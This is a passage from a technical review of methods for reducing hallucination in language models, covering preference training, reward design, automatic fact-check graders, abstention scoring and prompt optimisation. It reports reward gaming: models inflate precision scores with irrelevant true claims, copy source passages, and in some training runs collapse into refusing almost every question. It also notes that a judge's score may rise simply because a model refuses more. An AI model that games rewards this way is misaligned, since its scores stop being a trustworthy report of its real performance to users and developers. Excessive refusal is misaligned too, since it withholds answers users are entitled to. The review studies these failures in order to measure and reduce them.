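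Separate rewards let a developer choose which errors to penalise most. An error rate per sentence can mislead because the model earns a factuality reward for every additional true sentence, whether or not the user needed it. When the researchers cut the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, the share of sentences that passed on factuality rose from 76% to 86%, but the answers grew by nearly half and the share of text that passed on relevance fell from 64% to 43%. With no relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. When the researchers removed the factuality reward instead, it answered directly, ignored the passages and hallucinated a lot.

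### Replacing the words that are wrong

If reviewers also supply the right words, the original and corrected answers form a pair that differs mainly in the errors. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried this on Muffin, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. Reviewers corrected about 1,400 of its answers. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. The largest group of corrections (41%) concerned objects, such as a person who wasn't in the picture.

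Yu and colleagues then changed DPO so that the corrected tokens count for more. Their score for an answer is

(1/N) · [Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ · Σ log p(corrected tokens)]

where N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, and γ is 5. If 5 tokens out of 65 are corrections, their share of the total weight rises from 8% to 29%.

The study's best-known result, a 34.8% fall in hallucination, is a relative fall in object errors only. On 146 test questions, the share of answers with an object error dropped from 33.6% to 21.9%, and the share with any kind of error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. About half of the second drop came from another part of the method, extra training on an existing set of human-labelled questions about images, which alone lowered the share with any error to 65.1%. This training didn't reduce object errors, so the fall in those errors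 seems to come from the corrections.

The extra weight on corrected tokens probably mattered little. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs gave the same rate of object errors, and its overall error rate of 57.5% differed by about three answers in 146. The form of the data seems to have mattered more. With 200 corrected answers, Muffin reached about the same hallucination rate as with 2,200 ranked pairs from an earlier project, LLaVA-RLHF.

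That comparison favours the corrections, because they fixed Muffin's own mistakes, while the ranked pairs came from work on another model. When Yu and colleagues used their corrections to train LLaVA, a different image model, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. A developer who moves to a new model may therefore benefit much less from the old corrections and have to collect new ones.

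### Letting a fact-check overrule the reviewer

Most existing feedback compares whole answers, and some of these comparisons reward the wrong one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who is asked for Australia's capital and prefers a confident sentence naming Sydney to the single word "Canberra". DPO would then train the model to say Sydney. The paper's method, F-DPO, labels each answer 0 if it is factual and 1 if it is hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them.

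It also changes the loss for any pair in which the preferred answer is factual and the other one isn't:

−log σ(β · (m − λ)), with λ = 100

Ordinary DPO gives a pair less weight as the model comes to favour the right answer. Subtracting such a large λ keeps that weight near its maximum. At β = 0.1, for example, a pair with a margin of 20 gets about 12% of the maximum weight under ordinary DPO and over 99.9% under F-DPO. Pairs with two factual or two hallucinated answers keep the ordinary loss.

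The researchers started from a public set of about 80,000 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini supplied the factuality labels. The researchers also had a language model make extra hallucinated answers by rewriting correct ones with two or three mistakes. They trained seven open models on the final set of 45,000 pairs, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers from 0 to 10 for factuality. An answer scoring below 5 counted as a hallucination. The table also gives results for AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general requests.

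| Model | Held-out pairs: before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before training | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
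| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models, which is good evidence that training on whole-answer preferences can do harm. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on every model, though Gemma-2-2B still ended up worse than before this training. On Qwen2.5-14B, the hallucination rate was 3.6% with swapping pairs alone, 3.2% with the changed loss alone, and 0.8% with both.

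The gains outside the training data are much smaller. On AlpacaEval, four models improved and three got slightly worse. The fivefold reduction in hallucinations that Chaduvula and colleagues report in their abstract comes from Qwen3-8B, but that model's rate on AlpacaEval rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Before training, it hallucinated in 42.4% of answers on the test that showed the reduction, compared with 1.7% on AlpacaEval, so something about the first set of prompts must have suited it very badly. F-DPO did better on TruthfulQA, where it raised Qwen2.5-14B's multiple-choice accuracy from 50% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

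GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged most of the results, so F-DPO may partly have trained the models to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Its scores correlated well with people's on a sample (r = 0.8), but it sometimes scored answers on something other than truth. When one model complied with a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, GPT-4o-mini gave the answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts, and gave another model's refusal a 9. Some of the measured fall in hallucination could therefore be due to more refusals.

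### Corrections that contain unfamiliar facts

Suppose the reviewer replaces Dellarosa v. Northline Air with a real decision that rarely appeared in the model's pretraining data. The corrected answer is true, but little of what the model already knows supports it. The model can memorise that one name, but it can also learn to name a specific decision whenever someone asks for one, and for most of those questions it will have to invent the name.

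In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training does harm. They trained Meta's Llama-2 7B to write short biographies, using 500 people for training and 183 for testing. They used both supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, and DPO. Some of the training biographies came from the model itself, and others came from the same model with a search tool, which made them considerably more accurate. An automatic grader split each biography into single facts and checked them.

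| Training | Facts that were correct | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| None, but with the search tool | 55.4% | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own biographies | 37.9% | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on biographies written with search | 35.7% | 23.7 |
| DPO, preferring the model's more accurate biographies to its less accurate ones | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| DPO, preferring biographies written with search to the model's own | 23.5% | 34.9 |

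The more accurate training data produced the less accurate model in both fine-tuning and DPO. The difference is small for fine-tuning but very large for DPO. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the biographies written with search contained facts the model hadn't learned, and that training on them made it more likely to make claims beyond what it had learned.

That is probably right, but DPO may have made the damage worse. All the preferred biographies came from one source and all the rejected ones from another, so the model could lower its loss by exaggerating any difference between the two. Its biographies ended up with about 48 facts each, while the ones it was supposed to resemble had about 35. This might also explain why F-DPO reduced errors on its own test even though its preferred answers, too, came from elsewhere. Some of its rejected answers were copies of the preferred ones with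 mistakes added, so they differed mainly in accuracy.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues first had the larger Llama-2 70B sort requests into those that need facts and those that don't. For requests that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon, the model learned from human answers as usual. For factual requests, it learned from answers the pretrained model had written. They then trained the model using DPO on two sets of answer pairs, one for following instructions and one for factual accuracy. The model generated both answers in every pair.

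FLAME raised the share of correct facts in biographies from 42.3% with ordinary training to 47.9%, and reduced wrong facts per biography from 35.0 to 28.5. The number of correct facts rose slightly, so the model didn't improve just by writing less. An automatic judge found the two models about equally good at following instructions. When the subject was obscure, the FLAME model tended to give a shorter answer with fewer errors. The pretrained model, given five example biographies and no further training, reached 53.1%, though it offered far fewer facts. FLAME therefore recovered about half of the accuracy lost in ordinary training.

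### How new facts damage old ones

Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model wrong about facts it used to get right. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked several small models simple questions, such as the capital of a state, 20 times each with different example questions in the prompt. They called a fact known if the model was consistently right and unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and held out another set of known facts to test whether the models would forget them.

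The models learned the question format in the first one or two passes through the data, and their accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as they began to learn the unknown facts. It didn't fall when the researchers trained on known facts only, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

They found two ways to prevent it. The first is to update only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens, and to freeze the rest. The model then learns the format but almost none of the new facts. The second is self-distillation, in which the developer saves a copy of the model after one pass over the known facts and uses it as a teacher. The loss becomes

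ordinary loss + λ · KL(teacher's predictions ‖ model's predictions), with λ = 1

so that training penalises the model for drifting away from its earlier predictions. The figures are for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights:

| Training | New facts learned | Known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning | 91% |
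| Ordinary fine-tuning without unknown facts | Not applicable | 95.8% |

Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak under ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points when only the attention layers changed. A larger model rated the self-distilled answers above a reference 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 47.2% for attention-only training.

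To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model facts about made-up places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic and by no more than 4 when they were codes. The model learned both sets completely, so a simple shortage of storage doesn't explain the difference. With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried names that mixed ordinary pieces with code. The more the model's internal representation of the new names resembled that of real cities, the more it forgot.

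Their mathematical account treats the model as a memory that links a vector k for each subject to a vector u for each answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η · ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the size of the step, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. A code has little overlap with Milan, so the same lesson hardly affects it. Self-distillation helps because it limits changes in the answers themselves. Penalties on changes in the weights worked much less well.

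An audit could easily produce the harmful kind of data, because court decisions, drugs and scientific papers have names that resemble one another. A batch of factual corrections in one of these fields may therefore damage what the model already knew about it. Nobody has shown this for legal citations, and the experiments used models of at most 8 billion weights, but there is no obvious reason why the mechanism would not apply to legal names.

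Kaplan and colleagues think their result counts against a purely behavioural explanation, in which the model learns to answer whether or not it knows. The model should learn that habit equally well from both kinds of made-up place, yet only the realistic names caused much forgetting. This is a fair argument about forgetting, but it doesn't rule out the habit that Lin and colleagues describe, because the forgetting test included only questions whose answers the model had known. A model that had started making up answers to other questions would lose no points. Testing for that would require questions on which the right response was to abstain.

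### Matching the correction to what the model knows

A developer could apply the same repeated-question test to each flagged case before training on it. If the model sometimes answers correctly, the developer can use that answer as the preferred one, as in FLAME. If the model never does, training it to abstain is safer than training it to state the missing fact. Where users need the fact, the developer can supply it through a search tool, or train on it with self-distillation and then check whether the model has become less accurate on related facts.

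Some flagged cases involve no unfamiliar facts. Hu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 similar everyday questions, four leading models had error rates between 3.6% and 36.4%. Changing "walk" to "drive" adds no new information about cars, so training on the correction carries little risk of teaching the model to present guesses as facts. However, that correction alone may not teach it to account for what other errands require.

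## Automatic graders that stand in for reviewers

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes during training, and reviewers can't score them fast enough. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $4 for checking one long answer by hand. Its training run used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each, so human checks would have cost about $64,000. At the 20 minutes per answer that Ji and colleagues reported, they would have taken over 5,000 hours. The delay is a bigger obstacle than the cost, because the model changes after each step, and training would have to stop each time while reviewers checked its new answers.

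An ordinary reward model is fast enough, but it only forecasts what reviewers would prefer and never looks anything up. An automatic grader checks the claims themselves. VeriScore, the grader that Chen and colleagues adapted, does the first three of these steps:

1. A language model reads the answer sentence by sentence and lists the claims that evidence could confirm or refute.
2. A program searches the web for each claim and collects the results.
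3. Another language model compares each claim with the results and marks it as supported or unsupported.
4. A formula turns the marks into a reward. The simplest is claim precision.

The original VeriScore took about two minutes to grade an answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by handling many claims at once on 32 high-end processors. The grader still marks a true but obscure claim as unsupported if the search finds nothing about it, and training then makes the model less likely to state it.

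### A reward for each statement

Wu and colleagues gave a reward at the end of each sentence, using reward models that had learned from people's error marks. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, do something similar without people. In their method, RLFH, the model in training grades its own answers. It splits each sentence into statements, reads matching passages from Wikipedia, and labels each statement as correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. It also rates how informative the statement is, from 1 to 5. The reward for a statement is

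α · f(truth label) · |g(informativeness)|

where f is positive for correct statements and negative for false or unverifiable ones, g converts the rating into a number, and α is a weight. A mistake about something important therefore costs more than a mistake about a detail. A program finds the words that the statement came from and gives the reward at the last of them. If an answer calls Alan Turing an American born in 1911, each of these errors earns its own penalty, and the true statements around them keep their rewards.

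On these rewards alone, a model could avoid most penalties by saying very little. RLFH therefore adds a second reward for each sentence:

β · log(μ + max(ε, Σ g(informativeness)))

The sum covers all statements in the sentence, β is another weight, and μ and ε set a floor. The logarithm makes the first informative statement worth much more than the fifth.

Wen and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 questions and tested them on three datasets, with a larger model as the grader. Average claim precision rose from 63.9% to 68.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.8% to 66.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama, a single reward for the whole answer gave 64.7% and a reward per sentence gave 66.9%, so locating the errors seems to account for much of the gain. Qwen also became more cautious, answering 59% of biography requests, down from 73%.

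Wen and colleagues recognise that a model that grades itself may approve its own errors. The Wikipedia passages reduce this risk because the model only has to compare two texts. The results show no obvious harm from self-grading. Llama scored 68.6% when the grader changed along with the model and 67.5% when a fixed copy of the original model graded it, and Qwen's two scores were equal. But the final test used the same kind of claim-checking as the training, so it could miss some of the same errors.

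### Training a cheaper copy of the grader

A developer can also pay for an expensive grader once and train a cheaper one to imitate it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label claims written by a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict these labels from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 with the probes and would have cost an estimated $344,064 with Gemini.

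One probe finds claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates the chance that each is a hallucination. When the chance is high, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the researchers multiply this score by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic. They run these reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which makes it harder for the model in training to raise its score by changing its activations instead of its answers.

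The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 points came from Gemma hallucinating less in the rest of an answer after the system inserted corrections while it was still writing. The remaining 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and insertions achieved roughly half of the full reduction.

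Without insertions, Gemma made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so it didn't improve by saying less. Detection is the weak point, since the probes missed 44% of hallucinations in the final test, while Gemma failed to resolve 42% of those they caught. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts. Prasad and colleagues audited some of its verdicts by hand, but outside that audit, any false claim that Gemini accepted would count as a success.

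Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, avoid live searches in another way. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the important supported ones as a checklist. They also train a small model on the checked claims to score truthfulness. During training, the reward depends on how much of the checklist an answer covers and on its truthfulness score. Grading takes 2.0 seconds per answer, compared with 10.9 for VeriScore on the same test. The checklist contains only facts the model has already produced, which should avoid the damage unfamiliar facts can do. Rewarding truthfulness alone raised precision but made the answers leave out much more.

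### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues tried to prevent such omissions with a reward in three parts. An answer in the wrong format gets −1, and any other answer gets

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore marks as supported. W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer to the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. The model generates four answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above their average.

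The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. An answer with a single true claim scores 1/2, while an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 30/41, or 0.73. Adding 20 true but off-topic claims to the longer answer raises its score to 50/61, or 0.82. With μ at 0.1, that increase is almost as large as the whole reward for relevance.

Chen and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. When they asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model said he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To find which parts of the reward prevented such answers, they trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different weights on those parts. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the new model's answer to the original's.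 All figures are averages over six test sets.

| Reward | Claim precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
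| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the reward covered only precision and detail, the model had the highest precision in the table and more supported claims than all but one other version. But its answers were the worst, and GPT-4o preferred the original model's nearly two times in three. The researchers found on inspection that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated the scores. Adding the relevance term to this reward lowered precision by about 7 points but raised the win rate against the original model to 51.8%. Adding it to precision alone lowered precision by less than 2 points and raised the win rate to 54.4%. For their main model, Chen and colleagues chose precision and relevance and set the weight on detail to zero.

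Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on pairs of answers that differed in precision. Its precision was almost the same, at 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. They credit the better result to both their reward and the use of fresh answers during training. Since the DPO pairs took no account of relevance, the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the fresh answers. They had no people check the final answers, because of the cost.

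### How sure a model should be before it answers

The reward also determines when a model should abstain. KnowRL, a training method from 2026, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Declining earns 1 point and answering earns 3p − 1 on average, where p is the probability that the answer is correct, so answering is better only if p > 2/3. Amatya, Setty and colleagues derived this threshold in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), a study that retrained KnowRL and four other methods. In general, if a correct answer earns c points, a wrong one w and declining a, the threshold is (a − w)/(c − w).

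| Scoring rule | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal penalty | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Triple penalty | 1 | −3 | 0 | 3/4 |

Kalai and colleagues blame the incentive to guess, shown in the first row, for the persistence of hallucination. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A penalty of L for errors has the same effect as a credit of L/(1 + L) for abstaining, so KnowRL's rule is equivalent to giving two thirds of a mark for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the scoring rule in each question, so that the same model could guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

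A threshold of 2/3 works well only if the model can tell which questions it is likely to get right. Llama-3.1-8B is right on 18% of the questions it attempts in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Answering at that rate earns an average of −0.46 under KnowRL's rule, so a model that couldn't tell its good guesses from its bad ones would do best to decline every question.

Four of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL runs ended up doing almost exactly that, refusing 97% to 100% of questions. A fifth run kept refusals near 0.2% by combining an initial supervised stage with the smaller training steps specified in the KnowRL paper. But its average reward was about −0.64, while declining every question would have earned at least 0, even after a 1-point penalty for bad formatting. The run seems to have avoided collapse because training never reached the behaviour the reward favours.

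On 500 SimpleQA questions, the accuracy of KnowRL's published model rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, much as its developers had reported, but this figure counts only the questions it answered. The share it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

Chen and colleagues' precision term has the opposite fault. A bare "I don't know" contains no claims and scores 0, the same as an answer in which every claim is false, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. An answer that admits ignorance and then changes the subject can score even higher. Amatya and colleagues, who call this method FactGRPO, prompted their first retrained version for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. Its answer, which stated that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do, scored 0.93 on the precision term.

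### Five methods on one model

Each of the five methods had reported gains with its own model, data and grader, so nobody could compare them. Amatya and colleagues first repeated each one in its original set-up, as far as the released materials allowed.

| Method | What it trains on | Result in its own set-up |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by claim precision | Precision 2.6 points above ordinary training on biographies (published: 5.6), but a 37.7% win rate for helpfulness (published: 51.2%) |
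| FactAlign | A grader's verdicts on whole answers and single sentences | The released model gained 2.7 points on a combined score for precision and detail; the retrained one lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Points for correct, wrong and declined answers | Accuracy gain reproduced, with far more refusals |
| FactGRPO | Chen and colleagues' reward | Precision up by 1.1 and 2.8 points on two test sets (published: about 20 on each) |
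| FAITH | Points that depend on whether the model seems to know the answer | Precision up by 0.3 points (published, without its final search step: 1.2), and almost no refusals |

They then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to follow instructions. The common test had 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the 817 TruthfulQA questions about misconceptions, 495 requests for biographies and 253 general factual requests called Alpaca-Fact. GPT-4o graded the short answers and VeriScore the long ones. SimpleQA questions counted as neither right nor wrong are those the model declined to answer.

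| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong | TruthfulQA: correct | Claims per biography | Claim precision: biographies | Claim precision: Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before these methods | 3.4% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% |
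| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% |

No method brought a substantial gain. A developer who looked only at SimpleQA accuracy would choose FactGRPO, which got 18 more questions right than the original model but also about 380 more wrong. Under KnowRL's scoring rule, the original model averages 0.73 per question and FactGRPO averages slightly less than zero. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, FactGRPO declined to answer over a third of the questions, so its correct answers fell sharply, but its wrong answers also fell, from about 48% to 40%.

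FAITH's biographies have the highest precision in the table because they contain very little. Its supervised stage trained on the short reference answers of quiz datasets, and the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. On Alpaca-Fact, most of its answers contained no claims, and VeriScore counts such answers as zero precision. Excluding them raises FAITH's precision from 10.1% to 78.1%.

The only other significant gain came from FactGRPO on biographies, after Amatya and colleagues had removed irrelevant claims. They used F1@K, which combines precision with recall and counts recall as full once an answer contains K supported claims. With K at 20, FactGRPO scored 0.342 and the original model 0.325. With K at 23, the difference was no longer significant.

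The reinforcement or preference stage had very little effect. In the four methods with their own supervised stage, it changed accuracy on the short questions by at most 0.7 percentage points. FactGRPO's large shifts on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA were already present after supervised training. Amatya and colleagues think the supervised stage sets the format and length of the answers, which leaves little for the reward to change.

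They also blame the rewards, and FactGRPO's reward does increase with what they call filler claims, which are true but irrelevant. For every method except FAITH, about two fifths of the long answers contained such claims. But among these methods, FactGRPO had the lowest share on biographies, at 36%. Removing irrelevant claims also lowered its precision the least on biographies, though the most on Alpaca-Fact. The study therefore shows that a model could exploit this reward, but it is weak evidence that training taught FactGRPO's model to do so.

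### How often the grader was right

Two of the study's authors checked VeriScore by hand on 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, with equal numbers that VeriScore had accepted and rejected. Each reviewed all 300 independently, without seeing VeriScore's labels, and both judged that 24 weren't claims. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both labelled (kappa 0.50). VeriScore's label matched theirs on 84% of the claims they agreed on (kappa 0.65).

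VeriScore was wrong much more often when it rejected a claim than when it accepted one. Among claims with a shared verdict, it was correct on 97% of those it accepted and only 65% of those it rejected. If these rates held generally, a measured precision of 35% would mean a true precision of about 57%. In training, a grader like this would rarely reward an unsupported claim but would often penalise a supported one. The filter for irrelevant claims had a similar bias. It was correct on 99% of the claims it kept and 55% of those it removed, so there is probably less filler than it appears.

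These percentages may overstate the grader's accuracy because they leave out the claims on which the two people disagreed, which were probably harder to judge. The reviewers also judged each claim only by the evidence they were given. If a web page repeated a falsehood, both they and VeriScore would have labeled the claim supported.

The choice of evidence affected the results more than any of the methods did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers, and FLAME and FactGRPO moved from just below the original model to above it. Using a different language model as judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, but FactGRPO and FAITH still showed large losses.

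### What the reproduction leaves open

For the common test, the researchers used one model with 8 billion weights and trained each method once, so the results don't show how much runs vary. In the reinforcement or preference stage, they trained only small adapters, which are weights added to the model while the original ones stay fixed. They also trained for less time than the original developers did. Larger models, full training or another run could give different results.

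The comparison is least fair to FLAME and FactGRPO. FLAME depends on training a model on its own answers, but in the common test its supervised stage used answers from Llama-2 70B and from people. FactGRPO used the same starting model and essentially the same reward as Chen and colleagues, but was trained for only 400 steps instead of about 3,700. Its average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80.

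The reward hardly rose in the reproduction, so that run can't show what happens when it does. Chen and colleagues' 23-point gain in precision is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted. Testing it would take several full-length runs and reviewers who check both whether the claims are true and whether they answer the question.

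## Revising prompts from audited failures

A developer who can't retrain a model, or can't wait for the next training run, can still revise its prompt. Deleting an added line completely undoes the edit. But the added line applies to every request, including those the model was already answering well.

### Editing by hand

Suppose an audit of the legal assistant produces 40 flagged cases. The developer could use them like this:

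1. Group the cases by cause. Perhaps 22 cite decisions that don't exist, 11 misquote real decisions, and 7 rely on decisions that a higher court later overturned.
2. Write one instruction for each cause that an instruction can fix. "Copy quotations word for word from the retrieved text" might stop the misquotations. The overturned decisions probably need a better search tool, because no wording can supply a judgment that the model never sees.
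3. Run the old and new prompts on the same questions, including many that the assistant had answered correctly.
4. Have reviewers mark both sets of answers without knowing which prompt produced them. They should count omissions and abstentions as well as hallucinations.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop in 18 experiments, each covering 25 consultations. In most of them, GPT-4 wrote medical notes from transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, marking sentences in the note that the transcript didn't support and relevant sentences in the transcript that the note left out. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

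The doctors found that 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) contained hallucinations and that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44%, compared with 17% of omissions), but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations 286 to 84.

The table gives the number of errors in 25 notes before and after three of the changes.

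| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New template and style rules, with "unknown" for missing details (experiment 3 to 8) | Major: 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note (3 to 5) | Major: 4 → 25; minor: 5 → 29 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Writing rules and fixed headings for notes in a structured format (6 to 11) | All: 4 → 3 | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

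The successful revisions clearly reduced omissions, but the evidence that they reduced hallucinations is weak. If two prompts were equally prone to major hallucinations, five such errors would split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 by chance about three times in eight. It is also hard to say which instruction helped. Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time, but experiment 8 had a new template, several new style rules and no warning that "every decision you take is life or death".

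The experiment in which the model extracted facts before writing the note produced 54 of the study's 191 hallucinations. This is probably because the model wrote from a list of facts, without the conversation that had connected them. A later experiment with a new template method also increased major hallucinations and minor omissions. A developer who had adopted either change because it seemed sensible would have made the notes worse.

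The 1.47% figure pools good and bad versions, so it isn't the error rate of a finished product. It is also the lowest in the literature according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, which gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%. The checklist cites a review in which only 2 of 30 studies tested their systems on data from elsewhere. Asgari and colleagues compared prompts on the same consultations that had guided the revisions, so some of the improvement may be specific to those conversations. They all worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product supplied the starting prompts. They report fewer errors than an earlier study had found in human notes, but notes written by their own clinicians contained slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's.

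### Letting a model write the edits

Pryzant and colleagues automated much of this work with ProTeGi, which they introduced in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023). A language model writes a criticism of the current prompt's failures and proposes edits. This criticism is the "gradient", by analogy with the numerical gradient that shows how to adjust a network's weights. Each round of beam search turns every surviving prompt into several new candidates, scores them on labelled examples and keeps the best few. After the last round, ProTeGi returns the highest-scoring candidate.

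Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, developed a later form that makes more use of written feedback:

1. Split the examples into a feedback set, from which the optimiser learns, and a selection set, on which it compares prompts. Score the starting prompt on the selection set.
2. Choose one of the prompts in the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
3. Run that prompt on a small batch from the feedback set. Record the model's reasoning, its answers, their scores and any comments on what went wrong.
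4. Give this record to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If the average score improves, add the prompt to the pool and score it on the whole selection set. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

In step 2, GEPA finds the prompts that score best on at least one example, drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every example, and picks among the rest in proportion to the number of examples on which each comes top. Suppose prompt A answers examples 1 to 8 correctly and prompt B answers only 8 and 9. A comes top or ties on eight examples and B on two, so GEPA revises A 80% of the time and B 20%. This gives B's better handling of example 9 a chance to survive, even though A has the higher average. With the small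 model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score on four tasks by 12.4 points, compared with 5.1 for beam search and 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the highest average.

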